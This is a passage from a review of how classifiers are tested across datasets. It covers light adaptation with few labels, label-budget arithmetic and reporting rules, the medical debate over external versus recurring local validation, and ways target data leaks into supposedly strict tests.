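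These experiments didn't involve a change of dataset, but label use should be counted the same way, because a method that uses target labels only for validation has still used them. *CAVA* (2026) uses 2,000 clean labels to estimate the value of other training examples, so it includes a baseline trained on those labels alone.

### Ways to adapt, from the least target data to the most

Normalisation needs target inputs but no labels. The developer measures the mean and spread of some quantity, such as brightness, in both datasets and rescales the target to match the source. For example, source photographs might have a mean brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and target photographs a mean of 130 with a standard deviation of 10. A target photograph with a brightness of 140 is one standard deviation above the target mean, so its brightness becomes 120. Developers can do the same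 with the features inside a network. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a heavier version called moment matching, which retrains the network with a penalty for differences between the source and target means and variances.

Normalisation can cancel out a difference in cameras, which may improve the ranking as well as the decisions. But it also cancels out a difference in patients. Suppose a feature averages 1 in eyes with glaucoma and 0 in healthy eyes, and that half the source eyes but only a tenth of the target eyes have glaucoma. The feature's mean is then 0.5 in the source and 0.1 in the target, so matching the means adds 0.4 to its value in every target eye and makes the healthy ones look more diseased.

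Choosing a new threshold usually takes a few dozen labelled examples. The developer runs the frozen classifier on them, tries every threshold and keeps the one that does best on a measure chosen beforehand, such as balanced accuracy. This changes sensitivity and specificity but leaves AUC and calibration unchanged. The main risk is noise, because with ten labelled positives, each one moves the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points.

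Temperature scaling changes the probabilities. The developer converts each probability p to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a single number T (the temperature) and converts back:

new probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer picks the T that best fits the labelled examples. An overconfident classifier needs a T above 1. With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.05 becomes 0.19, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. AUC doesn't change because the cases stay in the same order. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 also stay the same.

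This also means that temperature scaling can't correct a classifier whose probabilities are all too high. The developer has to add a constant to z instead. If half the source cases but only 10% of the target cases are positive, and nothing else differs, the right constant is −2.2, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.10.

Clinical researchers often try the smallest change to a model first. *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country* tested the OxRec risk model in Tajikistan, starting with the model unchanged. If its calibration was inadequate, the researchers could update the baseline risk (the constant) alone, or update it and multiply all the coefficients by a single factor, which has the same effect as a temperature. They would re-estimate individual coefficients only as a last resort.

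Retraining the last layer can change the ranking. The developer fits a linear probe to the network's final features, using the labelled target examples. This can move weight from a shortcut to a feature that works on the target, but it can't add a feature that the network doesn't compute. Retraining also means fitting many more parameters. A network with 768 final features needs 769 (a weight for each feature and a constant), and 50 labels can't determine them unless the developer penalises large weights or keeps the weights close to their old values.

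A related method stores labelled examples instead of fitting weights. *Retrieval-Based Cross-Domain Generalization in Optical Networks via Global Features* (2026) detects network failures by comparing new cases with the stored examples. To adapt, the researchers add labelled target examples to the store and keep the neural network frozen.

Few-shot fine-tuning continues to train the network itself on the labelled target examples, which can build new features and so, in principle, repair any of these faults. It can also do the most damage, because a network with millions of adjustable weights can memorise 50 examples, or get worse on the source dataset while it adapts to the target.

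To limit the damage, developers often train only a small part of the network. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze a weight matrix, train two thin matrices and add their product to the frozen one. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while two thin matrices of rank 8 together have 12,288, about 2% as many.

### Light training on the source is something else

The term LoRA describes how much of a network someone trains, regardless of the dataset. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, studied face presentation attacks, in which someone holds up a printed photograph or a video to fool a face recognition system. They trained each of 32 pretrained image models with LoRA on one of four public datasets at a time, then tested it on all four. They call this adaptation because it fits a general model to a particular task. But the training used no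 target data, so this is an ordinary strict test of classifiers that took little compute to train.

The error measure is 1 minus balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 50%. Averaged over the four source datasets, in-domain error ranged from 0.3% to 5.2% depending on the model, and cross-dataset error from 19.8% to 42.6%. InternViT-6B, a large model, had 0.7% error in-domain and 39.8% cross-dataset. Cross-dataset error also depended on the source. A small CLIP model averaged about 10% error on the other datasets after training on Replay-Attack, and about 33% after training on MSU-MFSD.

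Lorenz and colleagues didn't try light adaptation to the target, which they suggest as a possible next step, so their results aren't evidence against it, though the title could easily be read that way. They set each threshold on the source dataset, so part of the 20% to 43% error could be a threshold problem that a few dozen labelled faces would fix. But the features of the best models still grouped faces more by dataset than by whether they were genuine, which suggests a deeper problem. Testing the same models again with a new threshold, and then with a new last layer, would help show how much of the error comes from each problem.

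### How many labels it takes

About 384 random labels are enough to measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. For an accuracy of p and a margin of d, the number of labels is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

The product p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so people who don't know the accuracy in advance use that value, which gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384 labels. If the accuracy is really 0.9, about 138 are enough. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many labels.

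The formula assumes a random sample of independent cases. Ten photographs of one patient are not independent, so they provide less information than one photograph of each of ten patients. The formula also applies only to accuracy. If 5% of cases are positive, 384 labeled cases include about 19 positives, and a sensitivity of 0.80 measured on those 19 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

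Adaptation seems to need a second set of labels, because a threshold looks better than it is on the examples that someone used to choose it. Splitting 384 labels in half would leave 192 for testing and widen the margin to about 7 points. Five-fold cross-fitting avoids most of that loss:

1. Divide the labelled cases at random into five parts of about 77, keeping all the cases from one patient together.
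2. Adapt the original classifier with four of the parts, about 307 labels, and test it on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each part has been the test part once, starting from the original classifier each time.
4. Combine the results. Each case now has a prediction from a version of the classifier that didn't use its label.
5. Adapt the original classifier once more with all 384 labels, and put that version to use.

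The combined accuracy slightly underestimates that of the final version, which is adapted on more labels. Its margin of error is still roughly 5 points, perhaps a little more because the five versions share most of their adaptation data. If a layer was retrained, averaging the five AUCs is safer than pooling the scores, as with LODO. The procedure still works with only 50 labels, but the margin of error on accuracy grows to about 14 points.

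The zero-adaptation score needs no labels for adaptation, so the frozen classifier can be tested on the same 384 cases as the adapted one. Each case then has a result before and after adaptation. If adaptation corrects 50 errors and introduces 20, accuracy rises by 30/384, or 7.8 percentage points, but a hospital would want to look at the 20 new errors.

### Objections

Critics say that adapted scores would blur comparisons, and they are partly right, because papers count labels differently. *LAMP* (2026), a method for adapting image models with a few labelled examples, follows the convention of excluding labelled validation images from the count. *WasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting waste in images, includes them. Each of its runs with 100 labelled training images also used between 94 and 780 validation images, so the full budget was 194 to 880 labelled images. The remedy is to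 count every target label that affects the classifier, including those used for validation, and to give every method the same number. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan came close to this in *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), where they moved hate-speech classifiers between three datasets. They compared methods at matched budgets of up to 2,000 human labels, all from the same pool, and kept a separate test set.

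Adaptation also gives researchers more to tune, and the best score among many tuned versions tends to be too high. Shubeli and colleagues did not use the test labels for training or choosing settings, but they disclose that they picked the best adaptation method for each pair of datasets by its test AUC, so their top figure is probably a little high. *VLA-ZO* (2026), which adapts robot-control models to new camera angles, took a simple precaution. It used ten starting positions per task to choose a learning rate and left those ten out of the test. Zero-adaptation tests have the same problem whenever a team checks results on the target data more than once, but adaptation gives teams more opportunities to do so.

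The more serious worry is that adaptation turns a test of generalisation into a test of training on the target data. With enough target labels, what a classifier learned from the source no longer affects its score. In one set of tests in *WasteBench*, a detector already trained to find waste reached 85% of the in-domain result after training on 100 target images, while one that started from generic weights reached 93%. In another set, the figures were 78% and 77%. With that many target images, readers can infer almost nothing about the earlier training on waste from the adapted score.

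Small label budgets and a baseline trained on the target labels alone help separate the effect of source training from that of the target labels. If the adapted classifier doesn't beat that baseline, its source training added nothing useful. The adapted score shows the performance a user with that many labels would get, but it doesn't measure generalisation by itself. Its lead over the baseline shows how much the source training helped.

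### A combined report

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, recommend reporting adapted and unadapted results separately and stating how much access to the target each method had. They would also count any data that a method retrieves during the test. For a classifier, a full report could follow these rules:

1. Give the strict score first, and measure it before changing anything. Medical guidance already asks for this order: *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats an older rule that researchers should not update a model on new data until they have measured how well it performs there.
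2. State each label budget, including labels used for validation.
3. Keep the adaptation examples separate from a fixed test set, or use cross-fitting. In *How many labels do you need?*, the researchers took adaptation images out of the test pool, which used up the rarer species at large budgets and lowered one of the scores for reasons unrelated to the classifiers.
4. Repeat each adaptation with different random draws of labelled examples, because with five per class one odd photograph can change the result.
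5. Include a baseline trained on the target labels alone.
6. Give every method the same labels and the same number of settings to try.
7. Report how often adaptation made the classifier worse. It does happen: when Shubeli and colleagues retrained classifiers on their own confident guesses, the mean AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.647.

Medical researchers don't always follow even the simplest of these rules. *Quality and transparency of reporting derivation and validation prognostic studies* reviewed 96 tests of models that predict a further stroke. The researchers updated the model in 23 of these tests, but they reported results for the updated version in only 13 of the 23 and said they had tried smaller changes first in only two.

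Such a report might look like this for two invented classifiers. The scores are balanced accuracies averaged over 20 draws, and the brackets show in how many draws adaptation made the classifier worse.

| Target labels | Classifier A | Classifier B | Target labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.68 | none |
| 50 | 0.80 (2) | 0.71 (6) | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.83 (0) | 0.77 (1) | 0.82 |

B is the better choice for a user with no labels, and A is better for a user with 50. With 200 labels, A is barely better than a classifier trained without the source dataset, and B is worse than that classifier.

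### A worked design

Petrov, Vinayak and colleagues (2026) present their results in a similar way in *Temporal Generalization in fNIRS-Based Autism Classification*. They tried to distinguish 63 autistic children from 61 others using fNIRS, which measures blood flow in the brain with near-infrared light. The children watched 15-second clips of moving dots that depict a walking person. In each round, the researchers left one child out, trained a classifier on one time window of the other children's recordings, and tested it on that child. All the recordings come from one hospital, so the shift is between children and between time windows, but the same layout would also work for results across datasets.

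They reported two unadapted conditions alongside eight adapted ones and stated what data each could use. The table shows six of the ten conditions, with the range of accuracy across three networks and the different windows.

| Condition | Data from the left-out child | New-window data from other children | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted, tested on the original window | none | none | 54–65% |
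| Unadapted, tested on a new window | none | none | 55–70% |
| Fine-tuned on the new window | none | all | 66–70% |
| Trained to ignore which window a recording comes from | none | all | 75–90% |
| Fine-tuned on a few of the child's new-window samples | about 5% | none | 88–97% |
| Fine-tuned on the child's original window | all of that window | none | 96–100% |

This layout shows how much target data each gain required, but the last two rows have a serious flaw. Each child has only one diagnosis, so the samples used for adaptation carry the same label as every sample in the test. A baseline trained on the target labels alone would have exposed this by repeating that label and scoring 100%.

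The high scores in those rows are therefore not evidence that a short calibration session would help diagnose autism, because in a clinic the diagnosis isn't yet known. They also don't support the conclusion of Petrov and colleagues that differences between children are the main obstacle. The conditions that use nothing from the left-out child don't have this problem, so the rise from 55–70% to 75–90% is more informative. A fair test of adaptation to a new hospital would adapt the classifier using labelled recordings from some of the hospital's children and test it on others.

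## The case for testing at the place of use instead

A third group, strongest in medicine, thinks a hospital should test a classifier on its own patients before relying on it, and should keep checking afterwards. They think a test on a dataset that someone else collected settles little about whether the classifier will work at that hospital, even if it was adapted first. People who defend the strict score and people who want adapted scores beside it both rely on such datasets.

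### Replacing external validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argued for local testing in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, a letter to *Nature Medicine*. Studies of whether a model helps patients are rare, so external validation is usually the last test before a hospital starts using the model. They think it is inadequate for that role.

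Youssef and colleagues argue, in part, that hospital data vary with place and time, and not only because the patients differ. Many clinical models use "operational inputs", which describe how a hospital delivers care, such as how soon a doctor orders a blood test. If a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, the researchers would want to know why.

So passing a test at one site does not guarantee that a classifier will work at another. The letter's main example is a model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). According to *All models are local*, the longer preprint of the letter, Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts that at one large academic hospital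 the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Epic then announced that it would fit the model to each hospital's patients.

They also argue that an accurate classifier is not necessarily useful. Two hospitals can receive the same alert and respond differently, so the benefit depends on what the staff do, what that costs and what other work it interrupts, none of which is in an external dataset.

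The Epic case supports local testing, but it is a weak argument against external validation, because the later studies were external validations too. In them, researchers ran someone else's finished model on patients from a new hospital. The mistake was to assume that results from three health systems would hold at all the others. The evidence supports the published letter's claim that external validation is insufficient much better than the preprint's claim that it "may not even be necessary".

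### Why no model is ever simply validated

Medical statisticians had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why nobody can declare a model valid once and for all.

Patient populations vary, even between hospitals with the same admission criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of the patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. How much patients differ from one another also matters, because similar patients are harder to rank. In a test of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 on new patients, and about a third of that loss came from the new patients being more similar to each other.

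Measurements vary as well. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on the same 100 chest X-rays, all seven agreed on only 52. In another study, a network trained to detect hip fractures had an AUC of 0.78 on a random test split. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared patients of similar age, sex and build, with similar pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Cleaner data won't necessarily help, since a model trained on rough measurements can do worse on careful ones.

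Populations and measurements also change over time. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. At the start, in 2001, it predicted 5.6% mortality, and actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUC did not steadily decline over those years, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

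Van Calster and colleagues still want models tested elsewhere, and in more places, with the variation in performance reported as the result. They cite a model of COVID-19 deaths tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its pooled AUC was 0.77, but the range to expect in a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied far more. For every 100 deaths the model predicted, a new hospital might see between 23 and 189. A single external test would have given only one value from each range.

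They also object to journals requiring an external validation in every paper about a new model, because researchers may then report only the one setting where the result was good. They say that even good results from dozens of places would not guarantee that a model will work in the next one.

### What recurring local validation involves

A hospital starts by running the model unchanged on its own past patients whose outcomes it knows, and checking the ranking and the calibration. Van Calster and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. If 5% of patients have the condition, that means 2,000 to 4,000 patients.

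The next step is a silent trial, also known as shadow mode. The hospital connects the model to its live systems and records the predictions without showing them to the doctors treating the patients. Tests on past records can be misleading because the archive may include data that would not have been available when the model needed it. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past records, possibly in part for this reason.

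In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested their network, which used ultrasound images to predict which children with a swollen kidney would need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the network each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the network on both sets of images, and it scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. The 0.91 is more trustworthy than the 0.85, because the team had used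 the first trial's data to find the problem. No public dataset could have exposed it, because it came from the way the trial's own images were stored.

The hospital can also use the silent trial to choose thresholds for action. Kwong and colleagues had earlier set theirs to catch 90% of the obstructed kidneys. At that threshold, the model caught 97% in the second trial but correctly cleared only 54% of the others, so they had room to raise it and spare some children a false alarm. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a British team first ran a system for detecting abnormalities on chest X-rays in shadow mode, then used the results to decide how to configure it.

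Once the doctors can see the predictions, the hospital repeats the checks at intervals and updates the model when it drifts. This is hard because outcomes arrive late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking a substitute outcome that is known sooner, such as survival at five days for a model that predicts survival at 30 days.

A worse problem is that acting on a useful model's predictions changes the outcomes used to test it. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. The staff treat them all and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. Only ten of the flagged patients then deteriorate, so the model appears to be right 10% of the time instead of 40%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as the model gets better at improving outcomes. Hiding the predictions for a random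 group of patients would solve the problem, but that is hard to defend once doctors depend on the model.

Conversely, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outlook, those patients may do badly because they weren't treated, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that keep their accuracy after deployment while harming patients.

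High accuracy in local validation doesn't show that a model is useful, either. Youssef and colleagues say that local tests can measure usefulness, but a silent trial can't, because nobody acts on the model's predictions. Finding out whether patients benefit requires comparing their outcomes with and without the model.

### Where the debate stands

Few people in medicine now object to local testing. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues launched CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is developing guidance for silent trials. They want these trials to cover workflow, fairness and patients' views as well as accuracy. The group would ultimately like the trials to be mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

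Practice lags behind the case for local testing. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the predictions against what local clinicians found to be true. In November 2026 the non-profit ECRI was looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices after installation, Health Data Management (2026) reported in *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*.

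The idea of replacing external validation has found less support. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinical prediction research, calls external validation essential for any tool that people will use beyond the setting where it was developed. It also says that no tool can ever be "fully validated" and that researchers must repeat the tests as populations and care change.

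Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a middle position in *Targeted validation*, which is to decide where the model will be used and test it there. They illustrate this with T-MACS, a model developed in Manchester that predicts heart attacks in patients with chest pain. If only the Manchester hospital that supplied the data will use it, a careful internal validation may be enough. A London hospital would need a new test on London patients. Researchers have tested the model in Australia and New Zealand, but the results are weak evidence of how it would perform in either Manchester or London. When a hospital has no suitable data, Sperrin and colleagues recommend that it describe the "validation gap" between its own patients and those in the existing tests.

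This seems more sensible than a general rule for or against external validation. Youssef and colleagues reply that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. Those are good reasons to run a silent trial even when the populations look similar, but they don't make the earlier tests worthless.

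### Replies from the other two camps

Local tests need labels at every site, and hospitals use many models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that hospitals with any predictive AI used it for five purposes on average. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 71% said they evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 58% said they monitored all or most of them after installation. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate accuracy locally, so they would have the least evidence if local testing were the only source.

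Youssef and colleagues answer that even a little local data, collected over a short time, can be valuable, but this depends on how common the outcome is. The first kidney trial took about five months and included only 45 children with an obstruction, well below the rule of thumb.

A silent trial also comes too late for choosing between methods. No hospital is going to run 100 silent trials to compare the designs in the U-Net benchmark, so someone has to narrow the field first. Researchers developing a new training method may not have a place of use to test in. Mansmann and Ön (2025) want clinical guidelines to rely on systematic reviews of prediction models, and they say in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* that nobody can write those reviews without independent external validations. A hospital's own check doesn't help anyone else unless the hospital publishes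 it.

A local test also can't measure events that haven't happened yet. Until someone attacks a new product, the only evidence of its detector's sensitivity, though imperfect, comes from prompt attacks collected elsewhere.

Local tests also reveal little about why a classifier works. The hip-fracture network would probably have passed a local test at the hospitals that supplied its training images, since its AUC there was 0.78. Much of that performance came from clues such as the scanner and the priority of the order, which might stop working when a hospital buys new equipment. If they did, some patients would get wrong results before the next check, although supporters of recurring validation can reply that the check would catch the change and that a hospital needs a classifier that works there, whatever the reason. The kidney trial shows the opposite error. An AUC of 0.50 suggested that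 the network had learned nothing useful, when the only problem was the format of its images.

### The premise in dispute

The three camps agree on much in practice. When a hospital first runs an unchanged model on its own records, it is performing a strict test with itself as the target. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend leaving out one study at a time during development, which is the same procedure as LODO. They, Youssef and colleagues, and the supporters of light adaptation all want people to update models with local data. The combined report, which gives the unadapted score first, would suit a hospital well.

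Youssef and colleagues deny that generalisation is a property of a classifier. In their view, performance is a property of a model used in a particular hospital at a particular time, so a benchmark score shows only how the model did on that benchmark. The other two camps assume that generalisation is a property of the classifier itself, and that scores on a few new datasets, before or after adaptation, reveal how much of it a classifier has.

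The COVID-19 model suggests that the argument for local testing holds for single scores but not for collections of them. The next hospital couldn't have predicted its exact AUC from the results in 24 groups of patients, but it could have concluded that 0.95 was very unlikely. The results also showed clearly that the predicted risks would need checking against local deaths before anyone acted on them.

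## Whether contact with the target is ever zero

Few published cross-dataset tests avoid all contact with the target dataset. Setting a threshold on the test labels is easy to avoid, but copies of the target's images in the source dataset are hard to notice. Pretraining is mostly beyond the researcher's control, because many classifiers now start from a base model that someone else trained on images or text from the web. Contact with the target can change the score by a few hundredths of a point or by tens of points, and it doesn't always raise it.

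### Choosing a model by its target score

Researchers train a classifier with different settings, such as how fast the weights change, and save checkpoints (copies of the weights) during each run. If they keep the checkpoint with the best target score, they are using the target as tuning data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 partly because many papers didn't say how they had made this choice. They compared three rules:

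1. Source validation: hold back part of each source dataset, pool those parts, and keep the settings with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the target resembles the sources.
2. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation: run LODO within the source datasets, keep the settings with the best average and retrain on all the sources. This assumes that the target differs from the sources roughly as they differ from each other.
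3. Oracle selection: choose on held-back examples from the target itself. They allowed each method 20 looks, one per combination of settings, and no choice of checkpoint.

With ordinary training, the average accuracy over the seven image collections was 67.0% with source validation, 63.8% with cross-validation and 68.9% with the oracle. Looking at the target therefore raised accuracy by about two points over source validation. The oracle can understate what a method could achieve, because 20 looks at the target cover only a few combinations of settings.

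The effect is much larger on Colored MNIST than in the averages. This dataset contains handwritten digits with artificial colours whose relation to the label changes between domains. With source validation, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features that work with the same final classifier in every domain, scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. With the oracle, they scored 70.2% and 58.5%. A paper that used the oracle for IRM and source validation for ordinary training could have reported an 18-point gain for IRM, even though IRM had no advantage when both were chosen on source data.

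Under any single rule for choosing settings, none of the eight specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. The same was true in a later version with fourteen algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without such a rule is incomplete, and that researchers should label oracle results as such.

Since 2020, DomainBed's procedure has become the standard one, and ordinary training has been beaten. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists averages across five collections of 72.9% for SWAD, which averages the weights from many steps of training, and 69.6% for ordinary training. SWAD also came first in all of the paper's own tests.

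Researchers are still tempted to look at the target because source validation is an unreliable guide. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints that do well on source validation data often do badly on the target. Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a researcher can follow DomainBed's rules and still have used target results earlier to choose the range of settings to search.

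Researchers measured how much oracle selection, which chooses settings by their scores on the target, improves accuracy. They used two large collections with six domains each, training on three domains and testing on the other three. Choosing settings separately for each target raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points over source validation. When the same settings had to be used for all three targets, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%. They therefore recommend testing every trained classifier on several targets. Readers can check a paper for this kind of contact by asking which scores were used to choose the settings and how many runs there were. If the runs still exist, choosing the settings again on source data shows how much the target contributed.

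### Thresholds and preprocessing

Choosing a threshold on the target's test labels can only raise the measure it is chosen for. It can make even a classifier that guesses at random appear to do better than chance, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.56 on 50 positives and 50 negatives, and 0.62 on ten of each. The gain can be much larger when the source threshold fits the target badly, as it did for Verma's news classifier. A paper that reports the "best F1" on each target, or a different threshold for each, has probably set the threshold on the target.

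Normalising by target averages can raise or lower the score, and it sometimes happens by accident. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features by the mean and spread of the current batch during training and by stored values afterwards. If someone leaves the network in training mode, these layers rescale features using each batch of target images. A simple test is to run the classifier on one image alone and then in a batch with others, since a frozen classifier should give the same output both times.

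The opposite mistake is to process the target differently from the source. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, studied classifiers that identify the application or service behind encrypted network traffic. When they set the IP addresses to zero only in the test data, the F1 of two pretrained models fell by 11 to 13 points. When they also set the addresses to zero in the training data, the models regained almost all of those points, so most of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test data.

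A third model, ET-BERT, fell from 82.4 to 4.3 and recovered only to 35.3 after matched training. It may have relied on the addresses, or its pretraining may not have suited the altered format. In a cross-dataset test, a similar mismatch in file format between the two datasets would make a classifier look worse at generalising than it is.

### Datasets that share images or devices

Public datasets often contain images taken from one another. Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*. They also gave an unusually complete statement of the strict protocol, which ruled out using target images to update weights, choose checkpoints, calibrate or fine-tune. Their network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they normalised every image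 with ImageNet's fixed averages.

They also decoded all the images to pixels and compared a hash (a short fingerprint) of each, which finds identical pictures even when their file names differ. All 4,062 grape images in PlantVillage, a widely used plant disease dataset, were also in New Plant Diseases. All 1,598 images in a third dataset were in both. The table shows the accuracy for four of the datasets, where guessing among the four classes would give about 0.25. The GVLiD photographs were taken in vineyards, and the others were taken under controlled conditions.

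| Training dataset | Test on PlantVillage | Test on New Plant Diseases | Test on PDR2018 | Test on GVLiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| New Plant Diseases | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| PDR2018 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| GVLiD | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Without the overlap check, the nine cells in the top left would look like excellent generalisation, but a network trained on New Plant Diseases and tested on PlantVillage may have trained on the test images.

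Exact copies don't fully explain high cross-dataset accuracy, though. PDR2018 has 3,167 images and shares only 89 with PlantVillage, yet a classifier trained on either dataset scores at least 0.99 on the other. Either the two collections are very alike, or they share more images that the hash can't match, because resizing, cropping or recompressing a picture changes its pixel hash completely. Finding these near-duplicates takes a model trained to recognise altered copies and a person to check the candidates.

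Even this protocol allowed a little contact with the target datasets. Canoski and colleagues chose Swin-Tiny as the network design for the cross-dataset tests because it had done well on the in-domain tests of all the datasets, including those later used as targets. The scores were so close to either 1.00 or chance that this choice can hardly have mattered, but it would matter in a comparison of network designs.

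Two test sets can also be related without sharing any items. The encrypted traffic study by Yu, Lin and colleagues examined this using splits within datasets, where it is easier to measure. They varied the share of sending addresses that appeared in both the training and test data. Raising that share from zero to 100% increased accuracy by 32 to 33 points, but by only about 8 points when they masked the addresses and other identifiers.

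They then compared random splits of whole connections with splits that kept all the connections opened by one device on the same side. Grouping by device lowered the F1 of a model called YaTC from 78.3 to 23.2 on one dataset and from 99.1 to 75.2 on another. Neither kind of split put a connection on both sides, so a search for duplicates would have found nothing. The team asks researchers to state what they grouped by when splitting the data and which hosts or connections the two sides still share.

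Two datasets with different names can share devices, people or scanners. BP4D and BP4D+, two closely related facial expression datasets, would be worth checking for this. Such overlap normally raises the score. The only way to find it is to read how each dataset was collected and compare patient, device or site identifiers if the collectors kept them.

### What the base model has already learned

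Researchers in zero-shot learning, where the test classes must be absent from training, debated pretraining years earlier. Many papers took their image features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which included some of the "unseen" test classes. Xian and colleagues argued in 2017 that this broke the zero-shot assumption, because extracting features is part of training, and that tuning settings on the test classes broke it too. They could propose new splits without this overlap because anyone can compare class names with ImageNet's list. It is much harder to tell whether a base model was trained on a particular dataset, or on something close to it.

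Yu, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much of a target score comes from ImageNet rather than from the source datasets. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet's images and labels and trained it further on the source data in two ways. In linear probing, they trained only the last layer, so the classifier depended on ImageNet features. In fine-tuning, they trained every layer, so the source data could change those features. If the network were learning what it needed for the target from the source data, fine-tuning should have scored higher on the target.

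The table gives accuracy for five targets from two collections. Distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the mean and spread of image features in two sets of images, so a low number means the target looks like ImageNet.

| Target | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
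| Clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| Cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

On the targets most like ImageNet, more training on the source data made the classifier worse. Linear probing lost its advantage when the pretrained network was replaced with a self-supervised one, which had learned from images without labels. On the collection that includes the first three targets, linear probing's average fell from 67.9% to 43.4%, and fine-tuning's fell from 65.5% to 57.3%.

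Yu, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as leakage of test information through ImageNet's labels. They recommend that researchers who compare methods start from self-supervised or random weights. When they retested ten methods that way, RSC rose from seventh place to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth. Some of this reordering is probably noise. In a second leaderboard with a different network, the methods in second to seventh place were within 0.4 points of each other.

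"Leakage" also seems too strong. ImageNet has photographs like those in the targets, not necessarily the same ones. Linear probing can beat fine-tuning without any such contact, because fine-tuning may distort good general features, as the team mentions. Self-supervised features may also be harder for a single layer to use. But the experiment shows that training on the source added little on photographic targets, so the score there is a poor measure of generalisation from source to target. The recommendation makes sense for comparing training methods, but someone who needs a working classifier should start from the best weights available, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues accept.

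### How much exposure is worth

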